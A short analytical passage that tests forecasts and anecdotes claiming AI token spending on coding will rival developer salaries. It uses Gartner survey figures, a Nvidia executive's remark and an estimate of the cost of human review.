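El-Ramly reports a Gartner forecast that the cost of tokens for coding will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. El-Ramly then cites the same forecast to support the expectation that token costs will match the cost of human oversight in highly autonomous work. Both claims rest on this one forecast rather than on measured costs.

A developer at $60 an hour costs about $10,400 a month. In Gartner's survey, companies that spend $350 a month per developer would have to increase that about 30-fold to match this cost, and most of the roughly 6% that spend more than $2,000 are probably well short of it too. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use faster than that, but they don't face a budget like Accenture's.

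According to Landymore's headline, companies are already spending more on agents than human workers would cost. The main evidence is a remark to Axios by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, that for one team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." Catanzaro leads deep learning work, so that compute may include training experiments as well as agents. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips. OpenAI's median researcher is a better example, with usage of $2,400 a day at list prices. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, which is more than most salaries.

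Whether ordinary companies follow depends largely on how much of the work people still check. A developer who did nothing but review results, at 25 minutes each, could check about 416 a month. At $12 of tokens per attempt, that comes to about $5,000, half the developer's cost. For the token bill to equal that cost, the tokens for an average attempt would have to cost as much as the time spent reviewing it, or the company would have to stop having a person check every result.
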